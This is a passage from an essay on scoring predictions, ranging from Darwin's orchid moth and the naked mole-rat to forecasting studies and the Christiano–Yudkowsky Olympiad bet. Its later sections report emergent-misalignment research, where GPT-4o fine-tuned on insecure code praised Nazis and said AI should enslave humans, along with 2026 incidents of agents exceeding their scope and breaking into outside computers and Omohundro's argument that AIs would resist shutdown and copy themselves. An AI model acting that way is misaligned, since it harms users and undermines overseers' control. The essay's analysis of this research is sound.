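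In 1867 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace predicted more specifically that the insect would be a hawkmoth. He told visitors to Madagascar to look for it as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a long-tongued Madagascan hawkmoth and named it *praedicta*, meaning "predicted". Researchers have since measured about 130 of these moths and their African relatives, according to the Natural History Museum's *Moth predicted to exist by Darwin and Wallace becomes a new species*. The longest tongue was 28.5 cm, a little over eleven inches.

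So the prediction was specific, and Darwin published it 41 years before the moth had a name. But someone could have made a similar guess without any theory of evolution. In a footnote, Wallace reported measuring a South American hawkmoth with a tongue of nine and a quarter inches and an African one with a tongue of seven and a half. Anyone who knew that moths visit orchids could have guessed "a hawkmoth like those, with a slightly longer tongue." That guess would have been right, since the Madagascan moth was so similar to the African one that Rothschild and Jordan classed it as a variety of the same species.

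Divine design also fitted the moth as well as natural selection did. The Duke of Argyll argued in 1867 that God had designed the orchid, and he assumed that moths with tongues "of nicely adjusted lengths" already existed. If both sides expected the moth, finding it couldn't decide between them, though Kritsky treats the discovery as verification of evolution by natural selection. The discovery did count against the entomologists who had ridiculed the idea of such a moth.

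People were also quick to call the prediction confirmed. In 1873 W. A. Forbes asked in *Nature* whether anyone knew of such moths in Madagascar. Hermann Müller replied that his brother had caught a hawkmoth with a tongue of nearly ten inches, but in Brazil. Some took this as confirmation, and Darwin's son Francis later wrote that Forbes had given evidence of the insect in Madagascar. Even the 1903 find showed only that the moth existed. Nobody documented it pollinating the orchid until the 1990s. Wasserthal rarely saw hawkmoths visit the flowers in the wild, so he filmed them at night in large flight tents (*The Pollinators of the Malagasy Star Orchids*, 1997).

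Biologists still disagree about how the spur got so long. Wallace thought that spur and tongue had lengthened together, step by step. Wasserthal favours the view that orchids switched to moths that already had long tongues. *‘Good Heavens what insect can suck it’* (Arditti, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) mentions research suggesting that predators drove the moths to evolve long tongues and a special hovering flight. The moth's existence fits all of these accounts. A correct prediction supports the part of the reasoning that produced it, in this case the claim about how the flower works.

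Kritsky later made the same inference as Darwin about another Madagascan orchid, whose spur is nearly 40 cm long, and predicted a moth with an even longer tongue. Beccaloni thinks this very unlikely, because biologists know the island's larger moths fairly well. The orchid might trick the known moth into visiting without a reward, or it might pollinate itself now that the moth that once pollinated it is extinct. Both possibilities are sensible, but they were also open to Darwin. To judge how reliably a long spur indicates a long-tongued moth, we have to count Kritsky's prediction as well as Darwin's.

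### A mammal that lives like termites

The entomologist Richard Alexander made a prediction closer to what the aliens attempted, because he reasoned from an animal's living conditions to its behaviour. Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, meaning that a few members of the colony breed while sterile workers help raise the young. In 1974 Alexander argued that parental care had been especially important in the evolution of eusociality. Critics replied that birds and mammals are devoted parents too, so some of them should be eusocial, and nobody knew of any that were.

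Braude (1997), in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*, points out that Alexander could easily have explained the lack of known eusocial vertebrates by saying that insects have far more species and have existed for longer. Instead he asked what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if there were one.

His answer had twelve parts. He began with termites in a log, which have plenty of food around them and a safe nest that they can expand. Few logs could house a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live underground, which suggested a mammal and probably a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because small, scattered food favours animals that live alone. Plants grow such roots where wet and dry seasons alternate. The soil would be hard clay, which keeps out digging predators. The main predator would be something like a snake, which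 can enter a burrow but which one or two brave defenders can stop. He concluded that the animal would live in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

Alexander described the animal in lectures at seven universities in 1975 and 1976. At a lecture in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat. Jennifer Jarvis had studied that animal's ecology and physiology, but nobody yet knew how its colonies worked. *Eusociality in a Mammal* (Jarvis, 1981) reported that only one female bred in a colony of 40, and that the others fell into two or three castes that differed in size and the work they did.

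Some of this was less of a prediction than it sounds. A German biologist had described naked mole-rats in 1842 (Gadagkar 2021, *More Fun Than Fun*), and Vaughan could recognise the description because specialists already knew about the burrows and the soil. Alexander didn't know those facts, so they have novelty in use. But they aren't twelve separate successes, because an animal that eats tubers under hard clay in a seasonal climate is already quite likely to be an African rodent. Vaughan also picked the mole-rat out of all the world's mammals because it fitted.

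The real prediction was about the mole-rat's social life, which nobody knew. Alexander had originally claimed only that if a eusocial vertebrate existed, it would probably live the way he described. The absence of any such animal wouldn't have contradicted that. After Vaughan named a species, the claim became that naked mole-rats have a queen and workers, which a few litters born to different mothers could have refuted.

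The evidence has two weaknesses. Braude wrote about twenty years after the lectures and cites no dated text of them. Gadagkar says the lectures influenced Jarvis. If so, she may have known what Alexander hoped she would find, which would hardly affect a count of breeding females but might affect her judgment of whether the other animals form castes.

Alexander's success is still impressive. Suppose, using invented figures, that an animal fitting his description had a 30% chance of being eusocial if his theory was right, and that a burrowing rodent chosen without that insight had a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 30. The 1% is probably too high, since Gadagkar calls the naked mole-rat the only known eusocial mammal. Alexander also had an advantage the aliens lacked, because eusociality had evolved many times in insects and he could compare the cases. Yudkowsky counts only two cases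 of minds that can solve all kinds of problem.

### Twenty species, four foods

People remember the moth and the mole-rat because the predictions came true. Someone who heard only about the successes would overrate the method. Neptune, which Wallace used as a comparison, is an example. Urbain Le Verrier helped to find Neptune by working out what unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He later applied the same reasoning to Mercury and proposed a planet even closer to the sun, which astronomers looked for but never found.

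A food-guessing game with many unfamiliar species avoids this, because it counts the failures too. It could work like this:

1. An organiser who won't be guessing collects published feeding trials on obscure species and draws 20 at random. For each species, the organiser lists the food the animals liked best and three others from the same trial.
2. The organiser writes down the information set. Guessers might learn the animal's ancestry, anatomy and habitat and what its ancestors ate, but nothing about its behaviour in the trial. Anyone who already knows an answer must say so and skip that species.
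3. The guessers give each of the four foods a probability, add a sentence of reasoning, and hand everything in before anyone reveals an answer.
4. A baseline guesser plays too, using a simple rule. It finds the nearest relative whose favourite food is known and picks whatever on the list is most like it.
5. The organiser scores every species. The only ones dropped are those that break a rule written down beforehand, such as a minimum number of animals in the trial.

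Some of the foods should be ones the animal's ancestors never met, since the argument about ice cream concerns new options. We would learn very little from testing familiar foods, such as ants for an anteater.

With four options each, random guessing gets 5 of the 20 right on average. It gets 10 or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so a score of 10 is good evidence that the guesser knows something, provided the guesser was named in advance. If 20 people play and all guess at random, the chance that at least one reaches 10 is about 24%. The test can also miss real ability, because someone who is right half the time in the long run will reach 10 in only 59% of such games.

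Beating chance is an easy test, however. Anyone who knows that animals with sharp teeth tend to eat meat will probably pass. A theory of what evolution does to desires should do better than the baseline guesser, which has no theory.

Suppose a theorist gets 12 of 20 species right and the baseline gets 9. Both were right about seven species, which can't help us decide which is better. The theorist alone was right about five others, and the baseline alone about two. If neither were really better, the theorist would do at least that well on the seven species that only one of them got right about 23% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. With 100 species and the same proportions, the theorist alone would be right about 25 and the baseline alone about 10, and a lead at least that large would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. Twenty species can be enough to show that someone beats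 chance, but they are usually too few to show that a theory beats a sensible rule of thumb.

Asking for probabilities also exposes overconfidence. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each food, take the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 for the favourite and 0 for the others), square it, and add up the four results. Lower scores are better. This is what happens to guessers whose first choice is right half the time:

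| Probability on the first choice, with the rest shared equally | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no opinion) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.88 |

All four guessers would name the same foods, but the one who is 90% sure would score worse than someone with no opinion. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that knowing a creature's origins helps little in predicting what it wants, confident players should score badly too, and the best scores should go to players who keep their confidence close to 25%.

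### Why do cats like tuna?

The domestic cat can serve as an example of a test item, though not in a real test, because every guesser knows the answer. The four foods are rabbit, chicken, beef and tuna. Cats descend from wildcats that hunted rodents and small birds in the dry country of North Africa and the Near East. Cats must eat meat because it contains nutrients they can't get elsewhere.

A careful guesser might put 45% on rabbit, as the nearest thing to a large mouse, 30% on chicken, 15% on beef and only 10% on tuna, because a desert cat could never catch a big ocean fish. The baseline guesser, who goes by the wildcat's diet, also says rabbit. If the answer is tuna, the baseline is wrong and the careful guesser scores about 1.13, much worse than the 0.75 for giving all four foods equal probabilities.

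*Umami taste perception and preferences of the domestic cat* (McGrane, Gibbs and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Umami is the savoury taste of meat. The researchers confirmed that cats have both parts of the umami receptor, put the receptor into cells in the laboratory, and tested chemicals on it. Some nucleotides activated it, including IMP, which is found in meat and fish. Amino acids did not activate it by themselves, but 11 of them strengthened its response to IMP.

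The researchers then gave cats a choice of two bottles, usually with 21 to 24 cats in each comparison. In comparisons among four amino acids, the cats clearly preferred histidine to each of the other three. Tuna has a lot of both IMP and free histidine, and the researchers "postulate" that this may partly explain why cats find tuna so delicious.

The study contains some real predictions. A computer model of the receptor implied that it would not respond to glutamic acid, the main source of umami taste for humans, and tests on laboratory cells confirmed this. The explanation for tuna came after the fact. The researchers already knew that cats like tuna, and they looked through their results for something that tuna has plenty of. McGrane told Live Science, for *Scientists finally figure out why cats are obsessed with tuna*, that the team had wondered what cats respond to, given that they can't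 taste sweetness, which is a good question but not a prediction about fish.

The opposite-outcome check gives a mixed result. If cats were famous for loving chicken, the researchers could still have cited IMP and whichever of the 11 amino acids is most abundant in chicken. But the cats' preference for histidine would be harder to adapt to another food, because the researchers measured it without using tuna, and a food low in histidine would not have fitted the explanation.

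The cats in the study drank flavoured water and ate no tuna, and the researchers compared each mixture only with one of its own ingredients. Grimm (2023), in *The scientific reason your cat loves tuna*, writes that the cats preferred water with the tuna compounds "over all other dishes", which goes further than those comparisons. The mixture's advantage over an ingredient was statistically significant in every case except when IMP was added to histidine. So even the answer to this item, that cats prefer tuna to rabbit, rests on cats' reputation for loving tuna.

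Someone could turn the histidine explanation into an advance prediction. Like tuna, mackerel is rich in free histidine, and cod is not, so cats should prefer mackerel to cod even when the two are equally fatty and smell equally strong. If they don't, histidine is probably not what makes tuna special.

The evolutionary explanation is weaker still. Grimm says it's unclear why cats would have evolved a taste for tuna, and suggests it may have become useful once they lived with humans, since Egyptian artists depicted cats eating fish as far back as 1500 BC. But cats may not have evolved a taste for tuna at all. A receptor that evolved to detect meat could respond strongly to a fish that happens to contain the right chemicals, much as Falk Lieder's rule about imprecise detectors would suggest. Giving the same flavoured water to wildcats, whose ancestors never lived in a port, would help decide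 between the two explanations. If they like it just as much, Grimm's suggestion is unnecessary.

Tuna is therefore a fairly good equivalent of ice cream for cats. Someone who knew only the cat's ancestry probably wouldn't have guessed it, but someone who could test the receptor and knew what tuna contains might well have.

### How well experts foresee results

Nobody seems to have played the food game properly, but researchers have tested how well experts predict experimental results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had online workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes. Different groups had different incentives, such as a payment per hundred presses or a donation to charity. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15.

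The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the truth and beat 96% of the individual experts. Full professors and heavily cited researchers did no better than the other experts. The experts as a group made smaller errors than non-experts such as students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. So a group's average forecast deserves more trust than that of a confident individual, even an eminent one. But these experts were predicting how humans would behave in a simple task, and they had three results to guide them.

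*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well AI researchers and a language model could tell which of two research ideas had worked better in tests, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. On the same ideas, a language model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the model was right 77% of the time.

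The model's success seems to have come from its training on thousands of pairs with known results rather than from general ability. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of its day, did no better than chance on the same task, even when it could look up the same papers. The trained model may therefore guess well because it has learned what winning ideas tend to look like, without having a theory of why they win. On unpublished ideas, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63.6%, which is still better than chance.

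This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict an AI's desires by thinking hard about its training, because the experts knew the field and had only two answers to choose from. But the questions were probably hard partly because researchers rarely publish ideas that look hopeless, so the easy comparisons were missing. People might do much better on questions that nobody bothers to ask because the answers seem obvious.

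### Readers who stopped at a date

A person can't forget ice cream, but developers can build a predictor without knowledge of a particular case. A language model learns from its training text, so one trained only on text written before 1914 has no hindsight about the First World War.

Several groups have built such models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of models, each trained only on text available by a certain date. The researchers used them to predict the next day's share prices from financial news. Trades based on these models earned about as much for the risk taken as trades based on a much larger ordinary model, so the researchers concluded that hindsight had not improved the ordinary model's results much in this task. In late 2025 a group that includes the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a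 family of models each trained from scratch on historical text ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946.

An experimenter could give Alexander's test to a model with a 1974 training cutoff, describing the burrows, food, soil and predators of several dozen mammals and asking how likely each was to have a single breeding female. An unusually high probability for the naked mole-rat would suggest that the answer could be inferred from what biologists already knew. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on less text usually reasons worse and might miss something that a good biologist would see.

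But no model of this kind can stand in for the aliens in the ice cream story. People were eating frozen cream by the seventeenth century, and too little text survives from before then to train a capable model. Humans also wrote nearly all of what survives, and they mention the foods they like.

Information about the answer can reach a model even when the test uses a cutoff date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this can happen in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A developer's stated cutoff may be wrong, because later stages of training can add newer material. Experimenters often let a model search for web pages published before a certain date, but somebody may have edited a page since then, and the search engine may favor pages that later events made important. A model trained on old books can also pick up later information if a modern editor wrote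 the introduction.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asks an old model whether biologists will find Kritsky's giant moth before 2050, and scores only the questions that already have an answer. In 2026 the answer can be "yes" if someone has caught the moth, but it can't be "no" yet, because biologists still have 24 years to look. If every question has this form, a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks without any skill at prediction. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model with access to human forecasts can score well by copying them.

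The food game can give away the answer in the same way. Given a list of rabbit, chicken, beef and tuna, a guesser who knows nothing about cats might choose tuna because an ocean fish seems an odd food to offer a desert animal. Taking all four foods from the same trial helps, because the scientists chose them before they knew which would win. Collecting the guesses before anyone runs the trial helps even more. For example, the organiser could seal predictions about whether cats prefer mackerel or cod before filling the bowls.

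## Check what was predicted about AI before the results came in

Few people make forecasts about AI that anyone can score afterwards. In the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it reached human level. Yudkowsky answered, "not especially that come to mind". For the forecasts that do exist, you can look up what the person wrote and when, how sure they were, and what someone who disagreed expected, then ask how much the result should change your mind.

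### A bet on a mathematics competition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued with Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with large effects on the economy along the way, while Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. In November 2021 they looked for an earlier event they disagreed about and had trouble finding one. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of very hard problems for secondary-school students.

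Christiano first gave this a probability of 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking through ten past papers and finding them easier for a machine than he remembered. He thought an impressive system would probably miss gold on four of them, might just win it on another four, and had a decent chance on the remaining two. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was also about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16% and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more.

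Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. An AI built before the competition had to earn gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem on the exam, but Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, so a system built after the July competition and tested on old problems might have counted for the bet. Christiano addressed this in the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market about the bet on the prediction site Manifold. He said that by then he would judge the bet only on the 2025 Olympiad, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

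In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved the first five problems. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with students' results when the companies hadn't disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that a team that might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold if its leader gave it several days per problem or submitted only its best attempts. But a commenter on the original post reports that Christiano, who lost, confirmed the outcome, and the market paid out, so there is little left to dispute.

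Neither model solved problem 6, so Christiano's other forecast held. It had nearly failed a year earlier, when Google DeepMind's specialised systems won the equivalent of a silver medal and solved the 2024 problem 6. Only five students solved that problem, so it could easily have been called the hardest. But Christiano had written a rule in advance to use problem 6 unless it was geometry, or unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging). The second exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted instead, and the systems failed to solve it. They had also taken up to three days over some problems. Christiano would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the paper, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Without one, people could have argued after the 2024 results about which problem counted.

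### What a factor of two is worth

The likelihood ratio for the gold medal is 16% divided by 8%, or 2, so if you had trusted the two men's forecasts equally, you should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1. Christiano said all this beforehand. He had also suggested that people give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as himself after a gold medal, but moved that remark to a footnote after a commenter objected. The commenter thought 1.05 times would be more sensible, since neither man had put much effort into the question.

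The ratio of the two probabilities doesn't show whether either person had good reasons. Another commenter on the post gave 30%, so on this measure they did almost twice as well as Yudkowsky and nearly four times as well as Christiano, but the only reason they gave was an intuition that the task would be easier than most people think. Yudkowsky's number implies that he thought gold probably wouldn't happen, so although he was less surprised than Christiano, it would be odd to say he predicted it.

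To learn about Christiano's and Yudkowsky's wider theories from the bet, you would need to know how probable a gold medal was if AI progress is smooth and how probable it was if progress is abrupt. Christiano thought the bet provided little evidence about this. Few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems, so there was no trend to extrapolate, and he thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

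He did commit to changing his mind about two things, though. If an AI won gold, he said, his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. In odds, the first change is from 1:3 to 2:3, a factor of 2, and the second is a factor of about 2.3. He added that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold only in some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Very few people write down how a result will affect their views before they know the result. Doing so makes it much harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result, or for an opponent to call it a refutation.

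The result fits both theories fairly well. Google's score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, which looks like steady improvement. But forecasters were repeatedly caught out. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* gives their median date for an AI gold medal, which was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Whether progress looks smooth therefore depends on whether you plot the scores or the forecasts. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the original debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises as the claim that progress may look gradual in retrospect, when you know what to put on the graph. That is fair, but it also means he can't count the medal as a success for his theory just because the forecasts jumped.

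### An easy paper

There was also some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in an American competition that spring. So the AI systems could win gold without any new ability, and they had almost no chance to show one. Epoch AI credits them with reliability, because each had only one attempt at each long written proof and made no logical mistakes in five of them.

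Christiano expected this kind of luck. He had raised his number partly because some papers are easy and an AI would get four tries, and he said a system might win bronze one year and then silver or gold the next if the problems suited it. He also said in advance that he cared more about the hardest problems. His written reasoning turned out better than his estimate, which gave gold an 8% chance.

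Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made a more informative forecast shortly before the competition. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, quotes him as giving AlphaProof, one of Google's specialised systems, a 70% chance of gold. Nearly all of that 70% came from the possibility that the exam would have at most one hard combinatorics problem, in which case, he said, the medal would make headlines but not be very informative. The exam did fit that description, but the gold medals went to general language models, and he admitted that he hadn't expected those to write good proofs so soon. Because he gave reasons for his number, we can tell which part of his forecast was right.

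In the same discussion, someone wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen". Another participant pointed out that the market was at about 40% just before the announcement. The first replied that it had been around 85% earlier, and later mentioned having bet on gold at about 20%. Because of the recorded bet, this person had a much better claim to have predicted the result than most people who say they did. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, didn't claim to have predicted it. In 2021 he had forecast that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on a much easier set of math problems, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

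### The model that learned to write bad code

The Olympiad bet was about what AI could do, while the ice cream argument is about how training affects an AI's behaviour. The most useful case for that second question is an experiment whose result almost nobody predicted.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone might do when bored. On eight selected questions, it gave a harmful or hostile answer about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful or hostile answer to these questions.

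Selected questions can exaggerate an effect, so the researchers also wrote a longer list before testing the model on it. The rate on that list was about 6%. For comparison, they trained one copy on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user explained that it was for a computer security class. Both behaved normally. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the change. It seems to matter that the assistant was giving harmful code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

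The team found the effect by accident while working on something else. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, who led the work, reported that people found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Asking after publication would have been too late, because hindsight would have made it impossible to find out how predictable the result had been, as Fischhoff's students showed with the Gurkhas. The survey doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted the effect, since judging an item on a list is different from trying hard to work it out, but it is far better evidence than anyone has for the ice cream example.

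Explanations soon followed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside affected models and found a pattern of activity that was strongest on text spoken by villains and other morally dubious characters. Models behaved badly when the researchers strengthened this pattern and better when they weakened it. On this account, a model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and when it has to give sabotaged code, the easiest adjustment is to imitate someone who would do that. A few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

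The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the pattern and could have found that nothing happened, so it is more than a story made up afterwards. Anthropic researchers later tested a related idea, that if the model's view of its own character matters, telling it during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting should stop the harm from spreading. It largely did. People failed to predict the original effect, but they have used the explanation to predict new ones.

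The experiment supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers often can't tell how training will generalise, and the survey makes that support fairly strong. What it implies about the danger is less clear. When the results appeared, Yudkowsky wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome", and thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far. If teaching a model to write bad code also makes it hostile, then perhaps models store good things together, and teaching one of them helps with the rest. Other people took the result as a warning that a small mistake in training could turn a model against its users. Both readings are reasonable, but because hopeful and gloomy people can each explain the result so easily, it is weak evidence for either view.

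### Knowing what people value

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize founders who criticised the book, started a long argument about an older prediction with his essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He observed that GPT-4 can judge whether an outcome is good or bad about as well as most people can. He thought Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to build an AI that could do this before AI became dangerous. They replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, but worried that it wouldn't care about those values.

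Settling who said what requires reading the old texts. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that designers should then base the motives of more powerful machines on this. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise expressions better than humans, and no such picture would fool them.

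Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". A novice, he said, thinks the difficulty is forcing an AI to do what you want when it would prefer something else. He argued that programmers have to convey the boundaries of a category like "good", and that no set of examples they could give the AI early in its development would fully define them.

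But in the comments on that essay, he said that even an unfriendly AI would naturally form a category of things humans approve of, since it would need to predict what they might do to it. The category would include bribes and lies that worked. In 2013 his colleague Rob Bensinger published an essay titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

These passages show that the institute's defenders did not invent the distinction between knowing and caring after GPT-4 came out. The institute did not expect a superintelligence to be confused about human values, and Barnett took care to deny claiming that it did. He was talking about what people could get from a machine early on, while they could still use it to shape a stronger one. The 2008 passage is about the same thing, since it describes a problem of communication during the AI's childhood. A reader in 2008 would hardly have guessed from it that,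 fifteen years later, a chatbot that couldn't run a shop would give sensible answers to most questions about right and wrong.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders granted in 2022 that Yudkowsky, like most people, had probably been surprised by how well AI picks up vague human concepts while still incompetent at so much else. The defender also argued that present systems have learned only what people commonly say about goodness, and that the hard part is what people would endorse after long reflection, which even a very clever human can't fully state. Yudkowsky's 2008 comment makes the same distinction, so this isn't a new excuse either. But nobody can currently check the resulting prediction, because nobody knows what people would endorse after long reflection.

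*Magical Categories* contains a smaller claim that is easier to score. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Critics say this is more or less how AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself. Defenders reply that AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations, so its strength doesn't come from the network alone. In 2024 another DeepMind team trained a network that played at grandmaster level without searching, but it learned from a strong chess engine's evaluations of positions, which contain much more information than who won. Yudkowsky was talking about what people believed in the 1950s, and he was right about them, but his example still makes the general approach look more hopeless than it was.

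Suppose that in 2008 someone who thought communication was the main problem gave a 30% chance that a machine with good moral judgement would appear before a dangerous one, and that a more optimistic person gave 60%. Both figures are invented. GPT-4 would then count against the first view by a factor of 2, about as much as the gold medal counted against Christiano. You can test whether this is fair by imagining that GPT-4 had been hopeless at ethics. The same essay would surely have been quoted as a successful prediction, so GPT-4's success has to count against it to some extent.

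Evidence that AI knows our values barely supports or weakens the claim that AI will know them and not care, because people on both sides expected AI to gain that knowledge eventually. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

### Agents that went too far

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests or training, and that some had broken into outside organisations' computers. How far these incidents vindicate someone who had warned for years about dangerous AI depends on what that person had predicted.

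The best candidate is an old and fairly specific prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He considered a robot built only to play chess and argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety, because these things are useful for almost any goal. Few people in 2008 would have guessed that an AI might break into computers nobody had told it to access, so he deserves credit for that part.

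*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned instead that a system trained to get a high score would find ways to get it that its designers never intended. This also predicts that agents will overstep, but without assuming that they want resources or fear being switched off. To tell the two explanations apart, you would have to watch what agents do when no score is at stake. Omohundro's explanation becomes more likely if they still break into machines or resist shutdown, and the simpler one becomes more likely if they stop.

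A general warning that AI will "escape control" is worth much less as a prediction. It has no date and no criteria for what counts as an escape, so a critic could object that no quiet year would ever have refuted it. Its value also depends on which rival view it is compared with. The pessimists have done better than people who thought AI would remain a passive tool, and they took a risk by making their prediction when most experts disagreed. But plenty of optimists also expected that capable agents would sometimes do things they shouldn't, and that companies would notice and fix the problem. Incidents that companies noticed and tried to fix therefore don't favour either side much.

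Several of the incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, where the agents were supposed to break into something. An agent that attacks the wrong computer during such a test has gone too far in a direction its developers trained it to go. That is alarming for practical reasons, but it is not the sort of strange new want that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, like the human taste for ice cream or a taste for homes with a prime number of stones. Companies also report the runs in which something went wrong but not the uneventful ones, so nobody can say how often agents behave like this or whether the rate is rising.

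### Choosing the analogy afterwards

People who explain these results usually compare AI training to something familiar. Yudkowsky and Soares choose natural selection, Boudry chooses dog breeding, and Barnett and colleagues choose a child's upbringing. There are good arguments for each. Like a breeder, and unlike evolution, a developer directs the process, by deciding what an AI sees in training and what it gets rewarded for. Gradient descent, like learning in a brain, doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation as a breeder does. But a developer chooses an AI's rewards, while nobody can choose a child's inborn ones.

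What the ice cream example means can depend on whether an AI's training is compared to evolution or to a human lifetime. Quintin Pope, whose essay calls humans' love of ice cream "straightforward to explain", compares it to a lifetime. A person eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and goes back for more. On this view, nothing has gone wrong with the training, and to stop an AI from acquiring a bad habit in the same way, you would avoid rewarding it for that habit. A critic answered that a language model also has two stages. Its long initial training could correspond to evolution and its current conversation to a lifetime, in which case the comparison with evolution still works.

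Pope is right that a developer could observe a mistake like humans eating ice cream and correct it, while evolution had no chance to. But his account predicts only that people who enjoyed ice cream once will eat it again. The aliens had to predict that people would enjoy it the first time.

Both sides can choose which part of the biology corresponds to which part of the machine, and they usually choose after they know how the machine behaves, so the comparisons restrict them very little. Emergent misalignment is an example. As far as the record shows, nobody used any of the three comparisons to predict it, but it is easy to derive both it and its opposite from each one.

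| Comparison | Why bad code might make a model hostile | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | One gene often affects several traits, so selecting for one changes others | Some humans evolved to digest milk as adults without any change of character |
| Selective breeding | Soviet scientists bred foxes only for tameness and reported floppy ears and patchy coats as well | Breeders made greyhounds fast without making them fierce |
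| Learning in a lifetime | A person who cheats customers every day may come to think of himself as a cheat | Actors play murderers and go home to their families |

Even the facts in such a table need checking. Some biologists now doubt the story about the foxes because the animals came from fur farms where patchy coats already existed. The trouble with the explanation is that it sounds just as convincing whether or not the foxes are real evidence.

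An analogy can still suggest an experiment. If you think training a model is like breeding animals, you might expect certain traits to appear together, so you could name a group of traits, train a model for one of them and look for the others. If you think training is like bringing up a child, you might expect the order of the lessons to matter, so you could train two models on the same material in different orders. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, which can't happen if you wait for the result and then choose an analogy that fits it.

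### Marking your own work

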